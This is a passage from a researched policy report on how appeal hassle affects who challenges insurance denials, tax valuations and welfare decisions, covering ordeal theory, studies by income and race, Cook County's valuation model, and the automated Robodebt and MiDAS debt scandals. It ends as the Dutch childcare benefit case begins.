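Speed matters most when an institution decides against people who don't reply. US tax authorities audit about 500,000 claims for the low-paid workers' tax credit each year, mostly by mail. According to Health Affairs, about four in five disallowances happen because the letter never arrived, the person didn't reply or the reply was inadequate, rather than because of evidence of wrongdoing. Between 30% and 40% of the people audited don't claim the credit in later years, even though they are eligible.

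### The case for making people work for it

Many economists take a more favourable view of hassle. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an "ordeal", such as a long queue or a tedious form, can direct help to the people who need it most. People who could easily buy lunch won't wait two hours for a free bowl of soup, so a soup kitchen with a long queue doesn't have to check anyone's income.

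The same reasoning applies to insurance appeals. Patients and their doctors know things the insurer doesn't, such as how much pain the patient is in and how strong the case is. If appealing takes effort, people with little to gain won't appeal, and reviewers can give more time to everyone else. If appealing had taken a single click, Medicare Advantage plans might have faced 4.1 million appeals in 2024 instead of 470,000. Strong cases would have waited behind weak ones, and members would have paid for the extra reviewers through higher premiums or lower benefits.

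Let *p* be the patient's chance of winning, *B* the value of winning and *c* the cost of appealing. A patient who weighs these up will appeal when:

*pB* > *c*

Suppose an appeal takes four hours, which the patient values at $30 an hour, so *c* is $120. Appealing over a $350 blood test is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 34%. For a $20,000 operation, a chance of just over 0.6% is enough. So even in theory, hassle deters small claims as well as weak ones, but doesn't deter some very weak claims for expensive care.

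The inspector general's audit of denials from 2019 suggests that unappealed denials were wrong far less often than appealed ones, so people and their doctors seem not to appeal most of the weak cases.

Hassle also affects an earlier stage, when a doctor decides whether to request a service. *Administrative Burdens in the US Health Care Sector*, a Duke University dissertation, found that a prior authorization rule aimed at fraud greatly reduced health care spending without harming patients' health. Suing providers after Medicare had paid them was much less effective. Moynihan and colleagues, who usually criticize administrative burdens, accept that many serve legitimate purposes.

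### Whom does hassle screen out?

The theory's weak point is *c*, which varies from person to person. Four hours of phone calls is much easier for a retired lawyer in good health than for someone having chemotherapy. If two patients have equally strong cases and only the lawyer appeals, the ordeal has selected for health and experience rather than the merit of the case. Yaver's survey suggests that people also misjudge *p*. Herd and Moynihan (2025) argue in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* that people with the greatest needs may find burdens hardest to overcome, which is the opposite of what the soup queue is supposed to achieve.

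Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested this using the closure of Social Security offices, where people can get help applying for disability benefits. The closures left some people with longer journeys and more crowded offices, which is close to a textbook ordeal. According to Christensen and colleagues, the closures reduced applications from eligible people. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe disabilities, less education and relatively low incomes. It is hard to believe that these people cared too little about a disability benefit to make a longer trip.

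Who gets through a process is sometimes close to random. People who receive food stamps must periodically prove that they still qualify, usually with an interview. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared people with earlier and later interview dates. A later date left less time to reschedule a missed interview, and it cut the share who kept their benefits by 22%. Most people who lost benefits soon reenrolled, but a quarter were still without them more than a year later. They found that those who dropped out because of a later interview were as needy as the average participant, and so no better able to manage without help.

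The effect can also depend on when people face the hassle. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, studied Indiana's automation of its welfare offices. The extra burden tended to keep out less needy people when they first applied, as the ordeal theory predicts, but it tended to remove the needier people among those already receiving benefits, so averaging the two groups would have hidden both effects.

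These welfare studies measure need, which is not the same as having a strong appeal. For example, an insurer can correctly deny a very ill patient's claim. No comparable study appears to have varied how hard it is to appeal an insurance denial and then checked whether the people who dropped out had good cases.

The inspector general's audit estimated that most of the wrong denials were still in place three months later, which suggests that people gave up on strong cases as well as weak ones. Those patients may not have wanted the care enough to fight for it, as a defender of ordeals could argue, but that explanation is more convincing for a minor blood test than for a walker that someone needs to get around safely.

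The hassle of appealing is most likely to deter weak appeals without deterring strong ones when the person facing it can judge the case and has time to pursue it, like an experienced clerk in a doctor's office deciding which of 40 denials to appeal. A nursing home patient filing a fast appeal is in nearly the opposite position. The patient stands to lose care they already have, is ill enough to need skilled nursing or therapy every day, and may have only until noon the next day to call the reviewer. Some of the patients who miss that deadline will be the ones who most need to stay.

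## Who appeals, and who wins?

People with more money challenge decisions more often, whether the decision is an insurer's refusal to pay or the home valuation behind a tax bill. Where studies report results by income or wealth, richer people also win more often. The pattern by race is less consistent. Black and Hispanic people tend to challenge less, but in some studies those who do challenge win more. The reasons for these differences are harder to establish, because few researchers measure the resources people use to appeal.

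### Four resources that help people appeal

The 74-year-old woman whose plan refused an MRI could draw on four different resources. Money would let her pay for the scan now and dispute the refusal later. Education would help her understand the letter. With skill in dealing with bureaucracy, which the public administration researchers Ayesha Masood and Muhammad Azfar Nisar call administrative capital, she would know to ask which of the plan's criteria she failed to meet and to write down the name of everyone she speaks to. With social capital, she could turn to a niece who works in a hospital billing office, or to a doctor willing to spend half an hour on her case.

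Money, education and knowledge of how institutions work often go together, but not always. A retired benefits clerk may have little money but know exactly how to word an appeal. A surgeon who has just moved to the United States may be wealthy and well educated but not know how an American insurer works.

Miranda Yaver has also had to fight insurance denials as a patient. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze* (2025), Yaver lists the advantages that helped: a doctorate, English as a first language, a good understanding of health care and a job that left time for long calls during business hours. Yaver's insurer still refused to cover a migraine drug despite these advantages.

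In real cases it can be hard to tell which resource made the difference. SSN's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* describes Jessica, a woman with a severe immune deficiency whose insurer refused a treatment because she had not yet had a sufficiently life-threatening infection. She appealed for several months, took about a dozen courses of antibiotics in the meantime, and eventually had to ask her US senator for help. Her request relied on something closer to administrative capital, though it looks like social capital. Senators' offices take requests from any constituent, so she needed to know that she could ask, but didn't have to know the senator personally.

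An online form would help if poorer people appeal less because they can't make calls during working hours, but it may go unused if they appeal less because nobody they know has ever won. Income tends to rise with the other three resources, so a gap in appeal rates between rich and poor is consistent with either explanation.

The table lists what five studies measured. We have already discussed Yaver's survey, the interviews by Karusala and colleagues, and the survey on medical bills. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports on a study of denied insurance claims by Michal Horný and colleagues. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois.

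| Study | What people challenged | Resources measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Rationing by Inconvenience* | Insurance denials | Income, and beliefs about the odds of winning |
| Horný and colleagues | Denied claims for privately insured patients | Income and education |
| Liu | Home valuations | Home value, and whether the owner hired an agent |
| *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* | Medical bills | Income, education, financial literacy and personality |
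| Karusala and colleagues | Decisions about land and housing | Help from intermediaries, described in interviews |

The four statistical studies also record people's race or the racial makeup of their neighborhood. Race may be associated with several resources, but it isn't one itself. None of the four studies appears to measure whether people had a friend, relative or volunteer who could help them.

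### Yaver's survey of insurance denials

Of the 1,340 adults in Yaver's survey, 36% had experienced at least one denial, and most of those had experienced several. The Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) reports that Yaver found only modest differences in denials between marginalised patients and others, despite expecting marginalised patients to get more.

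*Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) used insurance records and found that the denial rate for preventive care claims was 2.11% for households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% for those with $100,000 or more. The rate was 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

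Both findings could be right, because Yaver counted people who had been denied, while the study of insurance records measured denials as a share of the care patients received. As Yaver points out, wealthy people get more care. Someone with 10 claims and a 2% chance of denial on each has about an 18% chance of at least one denial, as does someone with 20 claims and a 1% chance on each. The two studies also looked at different kinds of care, and preventive services such as cancer screening are usually free to the patient and rarely refused.

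Yaver found that the chance of appealing was three percentage points lower for each $25,000 less in household income, so someone with a household income of $25,000 was nine points less likely to appeal than someone with $100,000. Respondents who were pessimistic about winning also appealed less often, and most respondents guessed that insurers reverse fewer than 20% of denials on appeal. Just over half of those who appealed won.

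Black patients on Medicaid and patients in worse health were less likely to win their appeals, and Yaver's later accounts add Hispanic patients on Medicaid. Yaver attributes this to red tape and the health knowledge needed to appeal. That is plausible, but the survey could not establish whether the original denials were medically sound. Sicker patients may also ask for more expensive or unusual treatments, which insurers resist harder. The result for Black patients on Medicaid must rest on few cases, because only about 480 respondents had ever had a denial and not all of them appealed.

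Yaver's 111 interviews were with patients, doctors, former insurance executives and others. In *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care*, Yaver describes them as a snowball sample, meaning that participants helped recruit others. Such interviews can show what an appeal involves but not how common any experience is.

A patient named Samantha needed a bone marrow transplant for Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, but her insurer called the transplant experimental. She phoned the company day after day, sometimes from her hospital bed, and it took her more than a year to get treatment. Samantha thought she was lucky to have the advantages she did, and asked, "How is someone with four children supposed to navigate this?" A doctor employed by an insurer told Yaver, "We're told that denying things is okay because people can appeal."

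Winning an appeal doesn't always undo the harm. According to SSN, many people who won their appeals had put off care, and 45% of those who did said their condition got worse. Less affluent, Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to postpone care after a denial, so a delay of the same length may harm them more.

### Was it the patient or the doctor's office?

Horný and colleagues used insurance records, which avoid recall errors, to examine 51,299 denied claims from privately insured US adults between 2017 and 2019. The claims were for preventive care and for "shoppable" services, which patients can schedule in advance and compare on price.

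Only about 25% of these denials were contested, according to OR Manager (2025). Households with incomes under $50,000 were the least likely to contest and the least likely to win. They succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 52% for households with incomes above $100,000, according to HealthExec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*. A successful challenge saved the patient $136 on average, about 40% of the original cost.

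If people simply weighed costs against benefits, poorer patients should contest more, because a saving of $136 means more to them and they usually give up less pay for an hour on the phone. Horný suggests that many have jobs that don't let them spend hours on hold, which would make an hour on the phone cost them more than an hour's pay. He recommends an online form that patients can complete at any time.

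But Horný and colleagues could not see who had contested each denial. Horný told UMass Amherst that they first pictured a patient phoning the insurer, then realised that the caller could just as well be the doctor's billing office. A clinic would rather collect one large sum from an insurer than chase many patients for small amounts. So the income gap may partly reflect where poorer people get their care.

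Other evidence fits this explanation. In the data on preventive care, billing errors led to denials about twice as often for the least educated patients as for the most educated. Patients don't usually submit the bills themselves, so much of that difference probably arises in doctors' offices or at insurers.

*Variation in medical claim denials* compared safety-net providers, which treat the largest shares of low-income patients, with other providers. It covers 234.2 million claims from 2019, including some from Medicare Advantage. Insurers eventually paid 46.2% of the value of claims they had first denied from safety-net clinicians, compared with 51.3% for other clinicians. For hospital stays, the figures were 64.0% and 70.7%.

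Safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff, patients with more complicated coverage, or less power to negotiate with insurers. They may also provide more care that insurers are right to refuse to pay for. The study can't separate these explanations. The pattern also reversed for outpatient hospital services, where safety-net hospitals recovered a larger share of their denied claims than other hospitals (57.8% versus 50.9%).

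The size of a doctor's practice could also contribute to racial differences in appeals. Yaver notes that Black and Hispanic doctors are more likely to treat Black and Hispanic patients, and more likely to work alone or in small practices, where they may have to deal with insurers between appointments. Their patients could therefore lose an appeal, or never have one filed, because of the doctor's workload.

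The role of billing offices may also explain why education seems to matter in one study but not in another. Horný and colleagues found no link between a patient's education and the chance of contesting a denial or winning. In *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, people without a high school diploma had a 20% predicted chance of contacting the billing office about a problem bill, compared with over 60% for every other education group. Households in the survey had to make that call themselves, whereas a billing clerk can contest a denied claim without the patient doing anything. The 20% figure is very uncertain because only seven people in the survey had both a problem bill and no diploma.

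Personality, which none of the four resources covers, also mattered. More extroverted people and less agreeable people were more likely to contact the billing office.

### Property tax appeals in Cook County

Cook County, which includes Chicago, taxes each home according to an estimate of its market value. The county switched to a machine-learning model for these estimates in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Staff still check the estimates before the county sends them out. Owners who think the estimate is too high can appeal to the county Assessor and then to a separate Board of Review.

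Property tax records are better than health care records for studying who appeals, though the two fields are very different. They include every home whose owner didn't appeal, and owners don't have a doctor's office filing appeals for them, as patients can.

Liu analysed 3,703,054 property records from 2021 to 2024 and found that owners had appealed to the Assessor in 13.4% of them. The true appeal rate is higher, roughly 17% or more, because some owners went straight to the Board. These rates aren't comparable with the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage, which is a share of denials, because every home gets a valuation and many owners have no reason to complain about theirs.

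The table shows how results varied with a home's value and with the share of Black and Hispanic residents in its neighborhood. Each comparison is between homes of the same type, in the same township and year, with the other characteristic held constant. The home-value figures are Liu's estimates, converted to show the effect of doubling a home's value.

| Outcome | Average | If the county values the home twice as high | If all residents are Black or Hispanic, compared with none |
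|---|---|---|---|
| Owner appeals to the Assessor | 13.4% | +4.5 points | −5.4 points |
| Appellant has a professional agent | 61.9% | No clear difference | −12.4 points |
| Appellant gets a lower valuation | 50.4% | +15.9 points | +7.7 points |
| Size of reduction, all appellants | 4.6% | +2.1 points | +2.1 points |
| Size of reduction, all homes | 0.93% | +0.59 points | No clear difference |

Owners of expensive homes appealed more often and won more often. They also have more to gain, since the same percentage reduction saves more tax on a bigger bill. But the county's valuation is an imperfect measure of wealth. If the model values a $300,000 home at $400,000, that home looks more expensive in the data and its owner has a strong reason to appeal. Some of the difference may therefore come from errors in the valuations.

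Among people who appealed, owners in neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were much less likely to have an agent. Owners of expensive homes were not clearly more likely to have one, so home value doesn't explain the gap. Agents may look for clients elsewhere, or fewer people in these neighborhoods may know someone who has used an agent. Knowing such a person would be a form of social capital, but the records don't show whom owners know.

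Appellants from these neighborhoods nevertheless won more often, and got larger reductions. Horný and colleagues found something similar in health insurance: patients from minority groups were less likely to contest a denial but more likely to succeed than white patients. (Black and Hispanic patients still saved less on average.)

This is what we would expect if appealing is harder for some people than for others. By the formula in the previous section, a person appeals when the chance of winning exceeds the cost of appealing divided by the value of winning. Suppose winning is worth $600 to each of two homeowners. One has an agent and spends only $60 worth of effort, so appeals if the chance of winning is above 10%. The other does everything alone, at a cost of $300, and appeals only if the chance is above 50%. The second homeowner will appeal less often and win a larger share of those appeals.

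Liu's interpretation is roughly that owners in these neighborhoods appeal when the error is obvious. Horný and colleagues suggest that some minority patients may contest only denials that are clearly wrong. If so, a group's high success rate can mean that many of its members with good cases never appeal. Another possibility is that the county made larger errors in these neighborhoods. Liu could not observe how badly the county had overvalued the homes of people who didn't appeal, so the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

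Selection explains the results of rich appellants less well. People who appeal more readily should bring weaker cases and win less often, but owners of expensive homes appealed more and won more. Better evidence, larger errors or more forgiving reviewers could each explain this.

Across all homes, the average reduction did not clearly differ with a neighborhood's racial makeup, because where owners appealed less, they won more often and got larger reductions, which roughly made up the difference. But the money went only to the owners who won, so it did not help neighbors with the same error who never appealed.

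### What changed when the county replaced its model

Cook County also tried correcting the valuations before anyone appealed. Until 2018 it used simple statistical models for each township, along with poorly documented manual adjustments. That system valued cheap homes at a larger share of their sale price than expensive homes, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher effective rate.

The new system used a more flexible model and much more detailed information about location. In Chicago, the average error fell from 40% to 28% of the sale price, and the bias against cheaper homes fell by about half. Liu illustrates this with a $200,000 home and one worth about $543,000. The reform lowered the cheaper home's valuation by about 19% relative to the other, without its owner having to file anything. This would cut the cheaper home's tax by about $660 a year if the more expensive home's valuation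 stayed the same.

Appeals did not undo this improvement, even though owners of expensive homes use them more successfully. Liu's estimate of the improvement was the same before appeals as after both stages of appeal. Among homes that sold, the two stages together lowered valuations by an average of only 1.2%, too little to offset the new model's effect.

The same model did not make valuations fairer everywhere. In the northern suburbs, valuations were already reasonably accurate. In the southern suburbs, prices in cheap neighborhoods had risen quickly while the county's old values stayed frozen, which had already removed part of the bias. Price growth there then slowed just as the new model arrived, and the model valued those neighborhoods too high, so owners there still needed a way to object.

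The Chicago result is also somewhat uncertain statistically, because the county introduced the model in only three large areas, which gave Liu few independent comparisons. The main estimate has a *p*-value of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis also accounts for neighborhood race. But the change was large and appeared suddenly in the quarter when the new values took effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

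### What intermediaries do that information can't

Agents in Cook County are one kind of intermediary, but owners have to know to hire one. In interviews near Chennai and around Boston, Karusala and colleagues studied help from NGO workers, case managers and lawyers, which people did not have to buy in this way.

They call the intermediaries' work "accompaniment", a term from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer, who used it for health workers who stay with a patient throughout an illness and also help with related problems, such as a lack of money. Someone who accompanies a person learns from them what they need and keeps going until the person being helped considers the task finished.

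Suppose a family gets a letter saying that it has lost its place on a housing list because a document is missing. Even if the letter clearly names the document and the deadline, the family may need help getting the document. An intermediary can go with them to the office that issues it, notice that the clerk has entered the wrong name, and call three weeks later to ask whether anyone has replied. An intermediary can also often prevent the denial by checking the application before the family submits it. Karusala and colleagues found that this help mattered throughout the process, not just after a decision.

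Intermediaries may also help people feel entitled to object. Karusala and colleagues cite research on vulnerable people subject to AI decisions about loans, jobs and medical diagnoses. They tended to see the AI as an authority and to feel indebted or obliged, and were less inclined to feel sceptical or wronged. Telling people about a right to appeal won't help much if they don't think they were treated unfairly. Someone they trust, who has seen the same system make mistakes, has a better chance of persuading them that they were.

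The interviews can't show how many more people win with an intermediary's help. Researchers would need to compare similar people with and without that help, ideally in a trial that offers legal help to people chosen at random. The services in the study also didn't use algorithms. An NGO worker who knows which official to call might be less effective if that official can't explain or override a computer's decision.

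Free advocates who look for people in difficulty can reduce inequality, because they help those with the fewest contacts. Other intermediaries can widen it, such as a lawyer who helps only his own relatives. Karusala and colleagues argue that the institutions making the decisions should also do more themselves to prevent denials and make them easier to contest.

### The missing evidence on Medicare Advantage

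No published study appears to compare Medicare Advantage members who appeal with those who don't by race, income or dual eligibility for Medicare and Medicaid, a common marker of low income. The totals that plans send to CMS have no breakdown by type of patient.

The closest evidence comes from one nursing home in northern California. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* (Deardorff, Tominaga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of patients who filed fast appeals against the end of their stay. Of 453 admissions over 13 months, 47 led to appeals, 27 of them by Medicare Advantage members. Nine of the 47 patients had Medicaid, and two of those nine won, about the same proportion as among the other patients.

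None of the seven Black patients won, while 11 of the other 40 did. With numbers this small, that would happen by chance about 13% of the time. Deardorff and colleagues also did not compare the 47 with patients who left without appealing, so the study can't show who was more likely to appeal.

*Medicare Advantage prior-authorizations are linked to racial disparities* (Jones, Benyamine and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander Medicare Advantage members are less likely to get home health care in their last year of life than similar patients in traditional Medicare. Denials that nobody appealed could contribute to this gap, but so could doctors who never requested the care.

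The other studies are only a rough guide to Medicare Advantage. Most members are retired, so an inflexible job is less likely to stop them from calling their plan. Illness, memory problems and living alone may matter more, and a low-income member whose doctor has a good appeals clerk could do better than a wealthy one whose doctor has none. To find out, CMS would need plans to report each denial and appeal separately, record who filed the appeal, and link those records to Medicare's existing data on members, including whether they also have Medicaid.

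## What happened when welfare agencies left automated errors to appeals?

Outsiders know much more about welfare agencies' mistakes than about how often insurers wrongly deny claims, because several agencies have had to give their evidence to inquiries, auditors and courts, while insurers still hold most of theirs. In Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Arkansas, agencies used automated systems that helped them cut support or demand money back from people who had done little or nothing wrong. All of them could challenge the decisions in some way, but individual challenges took years to stop the errors, if they stopped them at all.

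Appeals failed for different reasons. Many people in Michigan never saw the accusation against them. Australians won cases at a tribunal, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else. When Dutch parents appealed, judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. In Arkansas, lawyers got further by challenging the rule behind all the decisions.

| Case | People or cases affected | What went wrong | What ended it |
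|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | About 433,000 people | Software spread a person's pay evenly over the year | A federal court case |
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | 53,633 fraud cases | Software treated mismatched records as fraud | The agency, after a lawsuit and press reports |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands, until 2019 | Tens of thousands of parents | Small errors cost parents a whole year's benefit | New court rulings and a political scandal |
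| Home care, Arkansas, from 2016 | A program of about 8,800 people | A formula replaced nurses' judgment | A state court order |

### How Robodebt turned correct reports into debts

Australians who receive benefits such as unemployment or student payments have to report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit falls as they earn more. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to check those reports against tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The software divided a person's annual pay evenly among the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who couldn't got a demand for repayment.

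Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it works badly for casual workers. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it has an extra flaw for students, because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and doesn't match the academic year.

A hypothetical student finishes her degree in December. From July to December she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In January she comes off benefits and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. By June she has earned $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

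| July to December | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,850. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the total to $6,435.

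The size of the error depended partly on the dates her employer reported. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the software often averaged pay over the employment period the employer had given the tax office. She would have avoided this debt if her employer had recorded her January start date, but not if it had put down the whole tax year. Correct dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. The excerpts also describe a whistleblower's warning that the system sometimes counted the same income twice because it misidentified the employer.

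The department had early evidence of the problem. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that pilot results implied about 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably wrong.

### The people who didn't send payslips

Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing the ones most likely to involve an overpayment, and could ask employers for details. The new system started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, and the department left the people concerned to find the evidence.

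People first got a letter saying that the tax office's figures differed from their own and asking them to confirm or update their income. If they didn't explain the difference, a second letter said how much they owed and that they could ask for a review. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy noted that people often struggled to produce payslips and bank statements from several years earlier.

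Replying could make a real difference. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action before Justice Murphy had debts that the department calculated largely from their own payslips, bank statements and other records. The department averaged the incomes of people who did not reply, could not find enough paperwork or accepted the tax office's figure. People with disorganised records, several past employers or too much else to deal with therefore probably received a disproportionate share of the false debts.

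The Federal Court found that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or almost nine in ten.

Some of them may have owed something. The government argued in the class action that certain people had been overpaid, even though averaging could not prove it. For some people, the department later recalculated the debt from real records and found that it was at least as large as the amount already collected. The department's demands were unlawful because it lacked the evidence it needed to make them, whether or not the person owed money.

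### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. First hearings were held in private, without the department, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then led the tribunal, reports in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 of these decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114.

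In March 2017 one of those tribunal members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of the questions and didn't discuss whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, the department decided it had no grounds to challenge it, but kept using averaging and did not cancel the other debts. It also did not tell tribunal members about Carney's decision when they heard similar cases.

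Tribunal members disagreed about averaging, and one member's decision did not bind another. This gave the department an argument for carrying on, but the disagreement was also a good reason to get a definite answer from a higher authority. Justice Murphy wrote that the government could have prevented much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court. There were already about 29 of these decisions by the end of May 2017.

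People who won at the tribunal no longer had a debt, so they had no reason to take the question further. That left the department, which had a strong reason not to appeal, because the tribunal usually published its second-level decisions and an appeal would have made the dispute public. Kyrou quotes a recommendation from May 2018 against challenging one ruling because doing so would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Royal Commission concluded that the lack of appeals had shielded the government from bad publicity, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

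Knowledge of the rulings did not spread far inside the department either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had never read the key 2017 decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, although the staff had other work. The department's most senior official, who was legally required to consider relevant tribunal decisions, never heard about the adverse ones.

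The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows collection.

### How the government finally lost

Other safeguards failed besides appeals. After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Her department had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The commission found that a second official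 had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

Legal aid lawyers eventually took the question to the Federal Court. In their first test case, the department reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero after she sued, which left the court with nothing to decide. They then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government agreed to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

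Australia has since changed its tribunal system to make such rulings harder to ignore. A new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. Its president must tell ministers about recurring errors, and a senior panel can issue guidance that other members must consider in similar cases. The government also restored the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that could have investigated the pattern of rulings had it not lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also approved Robodebt.

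Kyrou is confident that these changes together would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes, however, that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle, and Masterton's case shows that this could realistically happen. The duty to report recurring errors might solve this problem, because the president does not need to wait for a test case.

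### Who got their money back?

The government cancelled the averaged debts and promised to refund everything it had collected. In November 2020 it agreed to pay a further $112 million to settle the class action, mainly to compensate people for the time it had held their money. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

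The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants did not have. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set aside the earlier approval and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation.

The 2021 settlement paid eligible people without asking them to register if the government had their payment details, but the new one requires registration. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that people could not claim compensation unless they registered by March 6, 2026, although Justice Beach later admitted some who had missed the deadline. About 116,000 people, or 34.4%, had registered by then.

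Registering is simpler than fighting a debt, and most people who repaid money can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, but about two in three did not register. One objector had warned that vulnerable people would not realise they needed to register, particularly since the first settlement had not required it. Justice Beach upheld the requirement because the new settlement was more complex, and did not think the registration rate clearly showed either support or dissatisfaction. He accepted that many people in this group probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

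People who want more than the fixed payment must submit details and evidence of their losses. The last of them should receive their money by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

### MiDAS and the accusations people never saw

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with more serious consequences for each person. Its computer system, MiDAS, compared benefit claims with other records and could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

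Many of these findings also came from averaging. Suppose someone earns $650 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefits for the other seven. The employer reports $3,900 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, the person appears to have earned $300 in every week, including the seven for which they truthfully reported no wages.

In Australia, the department demanded money back plus 10%. In Michigan, the agency accused people of fraud and could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, so $2,000 of disputed benefits could become a $10,000 bill. It could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

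The agency did send questionnaires before it made a finding, but people who later sued in federal court said these went to online accounts they had stopped checking after they found work. They had ten days to respond, and the system treated no reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the ordinary appeal deadline had passed.

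Even people who received a notice could have trouble answering it. State auditors found in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It is unclear how many people appealed.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after some of the people it had accused sued in federal court and local journalists reported their stories. It then reviewed its old cases and found an error rate of 93% among those the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The agency's director later repeated the figure in a letter to the state's auditors defending the decision to buy a replacement system for $78 million (Dale, 2023).

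Michigan's 93% figure is much better evidence than the 90% error rate alleged for UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which comes only from denials that people appealed. Michigan's review selected cases by how the agency had decided them, so it included people who had never complained.

A second review covered about 28,000 cases in which employees had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had checked 14,454 of them by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Employee involvement may have prevented some errors, or the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but nearly half of the checked findings were still unsupported.

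Findings based on averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had since told the agency that it could not use averaged wages as proof that someone had worked in a particular week. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often did not. The 47.5% therefore includes people the agency could no longer prove guilty as well as people it knew to be innocent. Some of them may also have owed money because of an honest mistake.

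The agency refunded money it had collected on findings it later reversed. Getting compensation took longer, because Michigan gives people only six months to notify the state that they intend to sue. In a class action led by Grant Bauserman, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took someone's money, not when it issued notice of its finding. The ruling preserved the claims of two of the three lead plaintiffs. In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million later that year.

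### The Dutch parents who appealed and lost

Better notices might have helped people in Michigan but would have done much less for Dutch parents. Many of those parents knew exactly how much the tax authority was demanding, appealed, and lost in court.

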